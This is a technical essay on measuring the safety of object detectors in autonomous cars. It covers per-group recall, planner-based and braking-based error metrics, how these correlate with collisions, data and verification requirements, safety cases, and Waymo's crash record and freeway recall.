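| Recall for all pedestrians | 99.0% | 99.2% |

The score has risen and total misses have fallen from 100 to 80, but the detector now misses 70% of wheelchair users instead of 50%. The car may be no safer overall, because a miss of someone on foot may be brief enough for the tracker to fill in, while a detector that has never learned to recognize wheelchairs may keep missing the same person until the car reaches the crossing.

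mAP gives partial protection because a rare object class counts as much as a common one. If cyclists have their own class, a detector that is bad at finding them loses a noticeable part of its score, however few cyclists there are. But if the labels put wheelchair users in the pedestrian class, mAP averages them away just as recall does.

The remedy is to report recall separately for each group and set a minimum for the worst one. This requires choosing the groups in advance and labelling them in the test data. The hazard analysis can help identify people who are hard to see or cannot move out of the way quickly. Recall estimates are less certain for small groups, however. If a detector finds 50 out of 100 wheelchair users, its true recall for them could be between about 40% and 60%.

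### The same miss at 10 metres and at 50

Even within one group, misses differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres a second (29 km/h) towards a stationary car. If it detects the obstacle at distance R and starts to brake after a reaction time t, the constant deceleration it needs is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 2.4 metres before it starts to brake. If the detector doesn't find the obstacle until the car is 10 metres away, the car has 7.6 metres left and must brake hard, at about 4.2 m/s². If the detector finds the obstacle at 50 metres, braking at about 0.7 m/s² is enough. Missing the obstacle in one image lowers recall by the same amount at either distance.

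Speed matters even more. At 16 metres a second, the car must brake at 2.8 m/s² from 50 metres away and at about 25 m/s² from 10 metres away. No ordinary car can brake that hard, so from 10 metres it would crash. Hospitals have the same problem with a model that reads scans, since missing a harmless cyst and missing an early cancer can lower recall by the same amount.

Researchers have proposed many measures that account for such differences. Most are based on the car's planned path, the geometry of the predicted box, or the braking and steering that an error would require.

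### How far the planned path changes

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed judging a detector by its effect on the car's plan. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will be at each moment over the next four seconds. The prediction is a map of 30 cm squares, with a probability for each square. They run the network once with the true objects and once with the detector's, then compare the two sets of maps:

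PKL = sum over future moments of D(P, Q), where D(P, Q) = sum over squares of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the probability of a square given the true objects, and Q is its probability given the detected ones. PKL (planning KL-divergence) is named after the standard statistical measure D. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the car can only stop at the crossing or drive on. Given the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 90%. When the detector misses the woman on the crossing, that probability falls to 20%, and D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the plan stays the same and D is 0.

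But PKL measures how much the plan changes, not whether the change is dangerous. If a false detection raises the probability of stopping from 10% to 80%, D is again 1.15. A requirement that used PKL alone would treat a needless stop the same as a failure to stop.

The main evidence for PKL is that it matches intuition. Philion and colleagues generated scenes in which PKL and standard scores disagreed, and people sided with PKL 79% of the time. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL broadly agrees with mAP, but differs at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. For one detector, mAP was about the same whether the car was stationary or moving slowly (0.49 and 0.51), while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. This makes sense because a stationary car has less planning to do, so detection errors affect its plan less.

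The planner introduces errors of its own. It isn't given the route, so at an intersection it may lack the information to determine whether the car should turn. PKL also assumes that other road users don't react during the four seconds. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a different planner-based measure and gives examples of serious perception errors that PKL misses, including one that turned gentle braking into a violent jolt. The method of summarising PKL across many scenes also matters. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes taking both the mean and the median, but the median can stay close to zero even if the detector fails badly in a third of the scenes.

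### Whether the box covers the side facing the car

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, require the predicted box to fully cover the real object as seen from the car. The usual overlap measure does not capture this. If a vehicle 4.5 metres long is straight ahead, with its rear 10 metres away, and the detector places the box one metre too far away, the box and the vehicle share 3.5 of their combined 5.5 metres, an overlap of 64%. A box one metre too close has the same overlap, but it makes the car stop early instead of late.

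USC, short for "uncompromising spatial constraints", is the product of two numbers:

- **Coverage:** the share of the real object's area in the camera view that the predicted box covers.
- **Distance ratio:** the true distance divided by the predicted distance, with any value above 1 counted as 1. The ratio is averaged (as a geometric mean) over the nearest, leftmost and rightmost points of the object as seen from the car.

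In the example, the box that is too close scores 1. The one that is too far away looks smaller in the image and covers about 83% of the vehicle, if the camera is level with its middle. Its distance ratio is 0.91, so its score is about 0.75. (Anyone implementing the measure should take the formula from the 2022 paper. In the version that Liao and colleagues printed in 2026, the distance ratio takes the larger of 1 and the ratio instead of the smaller, so a box that is too far away would lose nothing.)

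USC applies only to objects the detector finds, so a missed pedestrian does not lower it. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 drives, each 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore. Half of NDS is mAP, and the other half measures errors in the position, size, heading, speed and attributes of the objects found. The averaging also discourages oversized boxes, which can get the maximum USC.

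In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) tested whether the direction of a position error affects how well a car drives. They added errors to the true positions of objects in recorded drives, then had a planner drive using the altered positions in closed-loop simulation. Higher driving scores are better.

| Error added to the true objects | mAP | Driving score |
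|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 77.3 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 77.3 | 0.925 |
| Headings wrong by 45 degrees | 100 | 0.654 |

The version of mAP in this test matches objects by the distance between their centres, so it stays at 100 even with a heading error of 45 degrees. Vehicles using two detectors with the same mAP can therefore drive very differently.

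Tanaka and colleagues propose a measure that rejects any box whose near side is more than 0.5 metres too far away. For nearby objects, the measure is 76.6 when boxes are too close and 24.7 when they are too far away, in line with the driving score. For distant objects it also drops, from 79.2 to 25.0, but the driving score barely changes. The drop is sudden because the added error of 0.6 metres was just over the limit. A fixed limit in metres is probably too strict for distant objects.

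The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Among real detectors, BEVFusion had a higher mAP than CenterPoint (68.4 against 56.3) but did worse on the new measure (26.0 against 36.9).

### How hard the car would have to brake or steer

The braking formula for the stationary car is a simple case of the measures in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, by Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues. They use three:

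- **Maximum deceleration rate**, for missed objects: the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss, allowing for the other vehicle's speed and acceleration.
- **False speed reduction**, for phantoms (objects that are not there): the average braking the phantom would call for, multiplied by how long it lasts.
- **Lateral evasion acceleration**, for both: 2y / T², where y is how far the car would have to move sideways and T is the time left to do it.

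The results are in physical units, which makes them easier to interpret than PKL values. One phantom stayed about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The braking needed to respond to it never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the total loss of speed was 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). For the vehicle that a detector missed for 38 frames, the braking measure reached its cap of 10 m/s², while the steering measure was only about 0.5 m/s². A gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free, but the steering measure does not check whether it was.

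Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to three detection systems on the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 data sets. They classed a miss as critical if it required braking at 4 m/s² or more, and a phantom as critical if it would cause a loss of at least 2.5 m/s in speed. They report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below these thresholds. The counts in their main table differ slightly, with 68% to 81% of misses and 87% to 99.7% of phantoms below the thresholds, depending on the system, the data set and whether the object was a car or a truck.

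Most errors were therefore minor by this standard, but the number of critical ones depends heavily on the test for a possible collision. Before an error is scored, the test checks whether the two vehicles could meet within five seconds, given limits on how fast each can accelerate. It ignores lanes and road edges. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were more than 1.75 metres to the side of the car's path, often on another road. Projecting each vehicle along a single predicted path instead reduced the number of critical misses on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47.

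The calculation can also understate the danger, because it uses the speed of the recorded car, whose driver could see the road. In one example from Argoverse 2, a detector missed a vehicle in the same lane for about 16 seconds. The braking measure peaked at 2.4 m/s², below the critical threshold, because both vehicles slowed to a stop. A car that relied on this detector might not have slowed down.

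The measure for phantoms has a similar problem. The largest false speed reduction in the study was 200 metres a second, or 720 km/h, which is faster than a road car can travel. The figure grew this high because the braking demand kept adding up while the recorded car never braked for the phantom. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, not for certifying that a system is safe.

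### Weighting errors by the likely injury

A collision at a given speed is far more dangerous to a pedestrian than to someone in a car. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies two numbers for each object, one for how urgent it is to detect and one for how severe the injury would be. For vehicles, urgency depends mainly on the time to a collision, and is close to 1 at one second and close to 0 at four seconds.

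For pedestrians, severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents, in which the probability of death is

1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012 × V² − 0.0525 × A))

where V is the vehicle's speed and A is the pedestrian's age. If V is in km/h, a collision at 50 km/h kills about 3% of 30-year-olds and 20% of 70-year-olds. The final score counts the worst miss 16 times and the next worst four times, so that many good detections cannot easily make up for one deadly miss.

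*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2020) assigns each critical miss a factor based on its likely outcome: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

These scores track harm more closely than mAP, but they depend on many design choices, such as the factors 16 and 4. *EPSM* treats a pedestrian as fully critical within a circle whose radius depends on walking speed and is usually 5 to 6 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 0.4 seconds, so the circle is much too small to include everyone the car has to detect in time to stop. A score used in a safety requirement should replace the default distances with ones derived from the speed and brakes of the car being assessed.

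### Correlations with simulated collisions

The most direct way to check a measure is to put several detectors in a simulated car and see whether those with better scores lead to fewer collisions. Two studies have done this, and the table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the number of collisions, ignoring the sign. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.

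| Measure | Liao and colleagues (2022), 12 models | Schreier and colleagues (2023), 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.903 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 | |
| Average of NDS and USC | 0.925 | |
| mAP with nearby objects weighted more | | 0.955 |
| Average change in planned path | | 0.770 |

The first column is the evidence for the claim that a safety-oriented score predicts collisions better than mAP. Liao and colleagues simulated a car parking itself while a pedestrian crosses the driveway. The car braked fully whenever it detected an object within its braking range. They ran each model 100 times, with different pedestrians, walking speeds and lighting, and measured the share of runs that ended in a collision.

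Twelve models is a small sample. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP and 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score. These intervals overlap, although a direct comparison on the same models could be more conclusive. The models are also not independent, since ten of them are fine-tuned versions of one detector, PGD. Five of those ten were trained specifically to improve coverage.

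This choice of models probably put mAP at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning with the new training method raised the average USC score by about 3 percentage points but changed NDS by only about 0.1. If the models' mAP scores were similarly close, they could explain little of the difference in collision rates.

The scenario also favours the new score. A box that is too close makes the simulated car brake earlier, and needless braking was not penalised because the study counted only collisions. On a motorway with a lorry behind, the same bias could cause a crash.

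Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion more favourable to standard scores in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 models. They tested each model on 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense simulated traffic, with the same tracker and planner, and counted every collision involving the car, regardless of severity.

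mAP did well here, and measures of how far the planned path changed did worse. (These were average distances between the two planned paths, not PKL.) Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955. This is plausible, because a car is most likely to hit something directly in front of it. With 16 models, however, these differences are also uncertain.

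The high correlations have two likely explanations besides the quality of the measures. Half the models had only half the training, so some were probably much worse than others, and almost any sensible score can distinguish a bad detector from a good one. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions, so a missed car that led to a collision also lowered the detector's score. Scores from a separate set of recordings would probably predict collisions less well.

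Together, the two studies suggest that mAP can separate detectors of very different quality but is less reliable for choosing between similar ones. This reading is tentative because the studies also differ in sensors, scenarios and planners.

### Training for safety and counting collisions

Liao and colleagues reduced the collision rate of the end-to-end network SparseDrive with training that weights each point of an object by (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α. If the centre of a vehicle is 10 metres away, a point on it 8 metres away has a weight of 1.56 when α is 2, and 2.44 when α is 4. Setting α to 2 cut the collision rate by 22.5%, and setting it to 4 cut it by nearly 30%. The larger reduction at the higher setting makes it more likely that the weighting caused the improvement.

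The collisions were rare and hypothetical, though. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 test moments. If the original rate of 0.111% is the share of moments in which the plan collided, the original network's plans collided in about seven and the best new version's plans in about five. Averaging over ten training runs makes the comparison more reliable than a single run would, but all ten used the same recordings. The published figures do not show how much the results varied between runs.

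"Collision" can also mean different things. In the open-loop tests in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), a collision is a planned path that overlaps a recorded object. In its closed-loop tests, an at-fault collision is one at the front or side of the simulated car. The SparseDrive figures are open-loop, so they do not show that a car would have had 30% fewer crashes. *NeuroNCAP* adds that nuScenes contains only normal, collision-free driving, so the dataset reveals little about how a planner would handle an emergency.

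### Scores that ignore replanning

In an open-loop test, the car cannot correct its plan. The test can overstate the danger when a plan crosses a pedestrian's path at one moment, but the next image shows her clearly and a real car would brake. It can also understate the danger, because on the road a small error moves the car slightly to one side, which makes the next error worse.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared planners' published results on open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant relation to closed-loop performance. Across eight planners, a combined score for collisions, staying on the road and progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. The progress part alone reached 0.83, but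 the collision part alone reached only 0.45, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight planners.

All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so their collision scores barely differed. The closed-loop score also rewards completing the route. These results therefore don't show that progress matters more to safety than avoiding collisions. Under one version of the closed-loop rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5 and driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, so driving too slowly twice lowers the score about as much as hitting a pedestrian. Before validating a measure against a "driving score", it helps to check how much of that score represents harm.

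*iPad* (2025) found that, among 20 saved versions of one planner, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests this may be because recorded traffic does not react to the car, whereas real drivers do. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react.

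### From a correlation to a safety limit

A correlation shows whether detectors with better scores tend to have fewer collisions, but not what score is good enough. Suppose cars using the detectors in a study hit between 20% and 60% of crossing pedestrians, and a score ranks the detectors perfectly. The car with the best detector still hits one pedestrian in five. Shifting every collision rate by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged, so the correlation can't show whether any of the detectors is safe. The *USC* paper leaves the threshold for deployment to future work.

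An estimate in the 2026 paper by Liao and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a correlation stands in for a limit. They consider an intersection where automated cars would have 5.48 collisions a year, and ask how much roadside sensors would help by improving the cars' detection score by 7.5 points. Their formula is

change in collisions = correlation × (spread of collisions / spread of detection scores) × change in score

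They set the correlation at −0.8, based partly on the parking study, and the spread of detection scores at 5 points. For the spread of collisions, they use the square root of 5.48, or 2.34. The result is 2.81 fewer collisions a year, a 51% reduction.

But 2.34 is the random year-to-year variation in collisions, which would exist even if the detector never changed. The formula should use the difference in collisions between better and worse detectors. The mistake is clear when the same calculation covers ten years. The intersection then has 54.8 collisions, the square root is 7.4, and the formula predicts 8.9 fewer collisions, a fall of only 16%. The percentage reduction from a sensor can't depend on how many years are counted. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions and call it an initial one.

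A limit, such as the maximum share of pedestrians that the car may fail to detect in time to stop, has to come from the safety target. This measure doesn't need weights for distance, speed and duration, because the stopping calculation already accounts for them. Somebody still has to choose the braking rate and reaction time. Phantom detections need a separate limit, such as the number of needless hard stops per 1,000 km, so that developers can't meet one limit by ignoring the other.

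### When standard scores remain useful

In the study by Schreier and colleagues, calculating standard scores took about four minutes per model, while driving all the simulated routes took three days. Developers who compare dozens of versions a week can therefore use mAP or NDS to discard the poor ones and simulate only the rest. Weighting nearby objects more heavily adds little work and may improve the selection.

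These scores also do not depend on a particular planner, braking rate or injury model, so it is easier to compare detectors from different suppliers, or to choose one before the rest of the car exists. Schreier and colleagues caution about their own results that a detector that looks good with one planner may look worse with another.

Safety can sometimes improve without a loss of accuracy. When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned PGD with extra weight on the near side of objects, its mAP rose from 46.9% to as much as 47.6%, and its safety-oriented score rose too. In SparseDrive, however, the general detection score fell as the collision rate improved. Developers should therefore track both accuracy and safety measures. A sudden drop in mAP is worth investigating even if every safety measure holds steady, because safety measures give weight only to errors that someone anticipated.

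## Gathering data and tests that show the requirement is met

Suppose the safety target means that the car may detect at most one in every 1,000 pedestrians at crossings too late to stop. The developers need data to train a model that meets this target, and different data to show that it does.

### What the data has to contain

The National Academies point out that training data specifies what a learned component should do, whereas a programmer writes this down for ordinary software. Most machine-learning research starts from existing data, but safety engineers have to state what data they need before anyone collects it. The first research gap their committee identifies is a lack of good tools for doing this.

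Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 data requirements for their crossing detector, grouped under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They then checked whether JAAD, a public set of videos recorded from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, met these requirements.

| Property | Example of a requirement | What they found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data resembles what the component will see | Crossings are of types found on UK roads | No UK recordings, and no pelican crossings (a British type with signals) |
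| Completeness: the data covers the range of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) | Images show a sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Most pedestrians are very close to the car, not 50 metres away |
| Accuracy: the labels are right | Every pedestrian has a correct label | Little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Balance: no relevant group has too few examples | Each relevant class and feature has a comparable number of samples | No control over how many samples of each there are |

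JAAD also had no fog, no running pedestrians, and no people with disabilities or carrying umbrellas. The missing distances are probably the most serious gap, because the requirement applies at 50 metres. The team's detector missed 8% of unobstructed pedestrians who were 100 to 200 pixels tall in the image, but 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels. A data set of mostly nearby people would therefore make the detector look much better than it is.

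Labelling errors do different damage in training and in testing. If labellers overlook people in dark coats in the training images, the model learns to ignore such people. If they make the same mistake in the test images, the test doesn't count the model's failures to detect these people, and it counts correct detections of them as false alarms.

Developers can also technically meet a balance requirement without achieving its purpose. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the data had to contain equal numbers of every road sign. To meet this requirement, the developers merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class. Merging them is harmless only if the car should respond to all of those signs in the same way.

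Artificial images can fill some gaps, as they did for heavy rain in the stop-sign data. Gauerhof and colleagues accept artificial images that look very close to real ones, but would prefer to film more crossings in the UK. If the same software generates the rain for training and for testing, a good result may only show that the model can handle that software's rain.

### Keeping the verification data separate

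Paterson and colleagues divide the data into three sets. Developers train and tune models on the first and compare candidates on the second. They don't see the third, the verification data, until they consider a model ready for release.

The separation matters because the model that scores best out of many may have done so partly by luck. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each of which fails in 2% of encounters, and tests them all on the same 100 encounters. Each model has a 13% chance of finishing the test without a failure. If the models fail independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 does, and the team would then release that model even though it is no better than the others.

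Randomly splitting a video's frames between the sets also defeats the purpose of keeping the sets separate, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The developers should assign each whole drive, and preferably each whole location, to a single set.

Training data needs enough examples of each group for the model to learn from. Verification data is meant to find failures, so Paterson and colleagues want it to contain more of the difficult but realistic cases. They recommend that testers collect it with an "adversarial mindset". As a result, the failure rate on this data no longer matches the failure rate on the road.

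### How many tests without a failure

If encounters are independent and a car fails in a share *p* of them, the probability that it gets through *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters, the team therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If failures do occur, it needs more:

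| Failures seen in *n* encounters | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The team should choose *n* in advance. If it keeps testing until the bound happens to look good, the confidence is lower than 95%.

A car that only just meets the limit, failing in exactly one encounter in 1,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. A car that fails one-tenth as often has a 74% chance. Developers therefore have to aim for a failure rate well below the limit to have a reasonable chance of showing that they meet it.

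Direct testing quickly becomes impractical as limits get stricter. Showing that a car fails in at most one in a million encounters takes 3 million encounters without a failure. If the car meets somebody in its path once every 1,000 km, that is 3 billion km of driving. Showing that the lane-keeping car meets its limit of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour takes 300 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars would have to drive day and night for over three years, with no failures and no changes to the software.

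### What makes the bound invalid

The *n* in 3/n is the number of independent trials, and here a trial is an encounter, not a frame. Gauerhof and colleagues found 25 videos in JAAD that show designated crossings. If each shows a different crossing, a perfect result on every frame would still support a limit no lower than about 11% per crossing.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested, so three thousand encounters on dry afternoons support a bound only for dry afternoons.

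Retraining is harder to deal with, because good developers do it when they find a failure. They collect similar images and train a new version, which probably handles that case better but, being a different function, may miss people the old one found. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free encounters goes back to zero, so a team that releases a new model every month may never reach 3,000.

Preparing a finished model to run on the car's computer can change it. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, that computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights at lower precision, so they repeat the verification on the car's own hardware.

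### Getting more from fewer tests

Engineers have several ways to reduce the amount of testing, and each replaces some of it with an assumption.

**Reweighting** corrects for a test that contains a larger share of hard cases than real use does. The team measures the failure rate in each condition separately, multiplies it by how often that condition occurs in real use, and adds the results.

| Condition | Share of real encounters | Test encounters | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
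|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Dry night | 15% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Wet night | 5% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 0.10% |

The car failed in 42 of 4,000 tests, or about 1%, but the estimate for real use is 0.13%. This estimate assumes that the team knows each condition's share of encounters and that these shares stay the same. If wet nights make up 15% of encounters in winter and daylight 70%, the estimate rises to 0.33%. As a precaution, the team could require the limit to hold for every plausible mix of conditions. The National Academies make a similar proposal for benchmark data, in which researchers would train components to keep risk below a tolerance across a range of scenario frequencies.

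Reweighting also shows that concentrating on hard cases can leave the failure rate in easy ones too uncertain. With no failures in 1,000 daylight encounters, the true daylight failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would add 0.24 percentage points to the total, more than the whole estimate. The team needs many more daylight tests because the car meets most people in daylight.

**Reliability models** extend the same idea. Engineers divide the possible inputs into many small cells and estimate how often each cell occurs and how often the model is wrong in it. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results to get the overall failure rate. If they can prove that the model's output is the same throughout a cell, and the correct answer is also the same throughout, one labelled image can represent the whole cell. Robustness in the machine-learning sense then provides evidence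 about the failure rate. The main weakness is the estimate of how often each cell occurs, because most cells in the space of all images will never contain a recorded image.

According to Paterson and colleagues, a safety-case template by Dong and colleagues combines HAZOP with a quantitative fault tree to derive probabilities for the basic events that involve a learned component, such as a wrong prediction. These probabilities are only as reliable as the conditions they are based on, as the examples of the train's obstacle detector and the passengers in wheelchairs showed.

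**Bayesian methods** start from a belief about the failure rate and update it with test results. Suppose engineers trust the design as much as if it had already completed 2,000 encounters without a failure. They then need only 1,000 more without a failure to support the limit of one in 1,000. Two-thirds of the evidence is the starting belief, so that belief needs its own justification. The previous version's good record could justify it, but the team has to explain why that record still applies after retraining.

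Peper and colleagues use a Bayesian update more narrowly, to test whether measured error rates still apply in a new environment. Their method assumes that the recorded runs are independent and that the engineers know the vehicle's controller and motion exactly. They tested it only on two simple simulated systems.

Closed-loop simulation can supply millions of encounters cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage. Using the results as evidence assumes that simulated images cause the same detector errors as real ones and that simulated people behave like real people. If the simulator has only 20 pedestrian figures, running it more times does not test the detector on any others.

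The choice of scenarios also limits what a test can show. The robotaxi company Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software into the simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence of how the software handles the mistakes people make, but the test can't reveal software mistakes that people rarely make, such as driving at speed into a lane closed off with cones.

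**Formal checks** prove a property for every input in a defined set, without sampling. In the stop-sign example, the tool DeepCert can prove that haze below a given level never changes the classification of the images in the verification set. The proof does not extend to other images, and it assumes that the mathematical model of haze resembles real fog. Such proofs also do not yet scale to large networks. Probabilistic model checking avoids this problem by replacing the network with measured error rates, but those rates depend on all the assumptions behind sampling.

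A team that uses any of these methods still needs real encounters. Simulation results, for example, are more convincing if the team has run some of the same encounters on a test track and found the same failures.

### Joining the tests to the claim about the car

A test result of "no failures in 3,000 encounters" does not show that the car is safe. The safety case supplies the missing steps. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram with separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. For the car at the crossing, the part that covers the detector would run roughly like this:

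- **Main claim:** the detector meets its share of the car's safety requirement throughout the ODD.
- **The model's requirement is a valid translation of that share.** Evidence: the derivation, expert review, and a simulation in which an artificial detector performs as badly as the requirement permits.
- **The data is good enough.** Evidence: checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
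- **The model meets its requirement.** Evidence: results on verification data that the developers had not seen.
- **The model still meets it inside the car.** Evidence: tests on the car's own hardware.
- **Somebody will notice if an assumption stops being true.** Evidence: a plan for monitoring the car in use.

The main claim then becomes evidence in the safety case for the whole car, alongside claims about the tracker and the brakes. These claims have to use compatible measures. If the car's safety case relies on a rate of one late detection per 1,000 encounters and the detector's safety case reports 99.9% recall per frame, the two figures look similar but measure different things.

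AMLAS takes the vehicle-level requirements as given, so Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with methods that cover the wider system, such as ISO 21448. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled how to define precise metrics for these requirements or how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

A reviewer can find many weaknesses without retraining or rerunning anything. The first to look for is a threshold with no derivation, like the mAP of 0.90 for stop signs. As with the lane-keeping car, it helps to ask how far the threshold would move under a stricter safety target.

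Developers can also easily check whether a detector's misses are independent. If it misses 5% of frames and the misses are independent, it should miss both frames in 0.25% of consecutive pairs. Developers can count these double misses in recordings they already have, so a safety case that multiplies frame probabilities should include this count.

The reviewer should compare the dates of a requirement's revisions with the dates of the test results to find out whether someone relaxed it to fit the model. Relaxing a requirement can be legitimate, as when the car slows down and needs less warning, but the safety case should then name the part of the system that compensates and show that it can. The lane-keeping study mentioned mitigations when it relaxed its accuracy requirement, but did not show that they could compensate.

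Evidence can also fail to match its claim. In the stop-sign example, one data requirement is that each box enclose the entire sign, even if something hides part of it. The evidence is that the labelling staff had training on partly hidden vehicles. This is probably a slip, but in a real safety case a reviewer should ask whether anyone trained the staff to label signs.

### Waymo's record on the road

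Waymo's driverless taxis have produced far more field evidence than any test programme described so far. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also calculates that crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

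The comparison counts every crash in which someone was hurt, regardless of fault. It reweights the human crash rate by where Waymo's cars drive, because some districts are more dangerous than others, but it doesn't adjust for time of day. The human rate is also corrected upward for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

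Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covering about 50 million driverless miles. The institute's researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars were serious enough for a police report, so a crash rate depends heavily on which crashes are counted.

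The overall figure is therefore good evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, but much weaker evidence about any one part of the car. A low crash rate could come from an excellent detector, or from an ordinary one combined with several sensors, a cautious planner and low speeds, so nobody could work out the detector's recall from the rate of 0.67 crashes per million miles.

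The average also combines very different situations. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of front-to-rear crashes was only 48% lower. The 88 front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of Waymo's total. Needless braking can cause such crashes, but the published counts do not separate those from crashes in which the driver behind was not paying attention.

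There is not yet enough driving data to show that the cars meet a strict limit on deaths. The 271.3 million miles are about 437 million km. Even if nobody had died, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of one death per 146 million km, which is worse than the German average of one per 250 million km in 2019. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than that average would take at least 7.5 billion km, about 17 times as far. This is why Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

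The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo considers them a check after the fact and relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

### The freeway closures

The comparison covers surface streets only, because Waymo's cars have driven too few miles on freeways. It was on freeways that the trouble arose.

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, according to TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. The Washington Times (2026) reports one incident on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Thirteen unrelated events over those 38 days would practically never fall on just three of them. The cars run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. Statistically, the 13 incidents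 are closer to three failures, each of which could have put many cars among the workers.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles whose software could let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

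On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports that the department based the ban on repeated incursions despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

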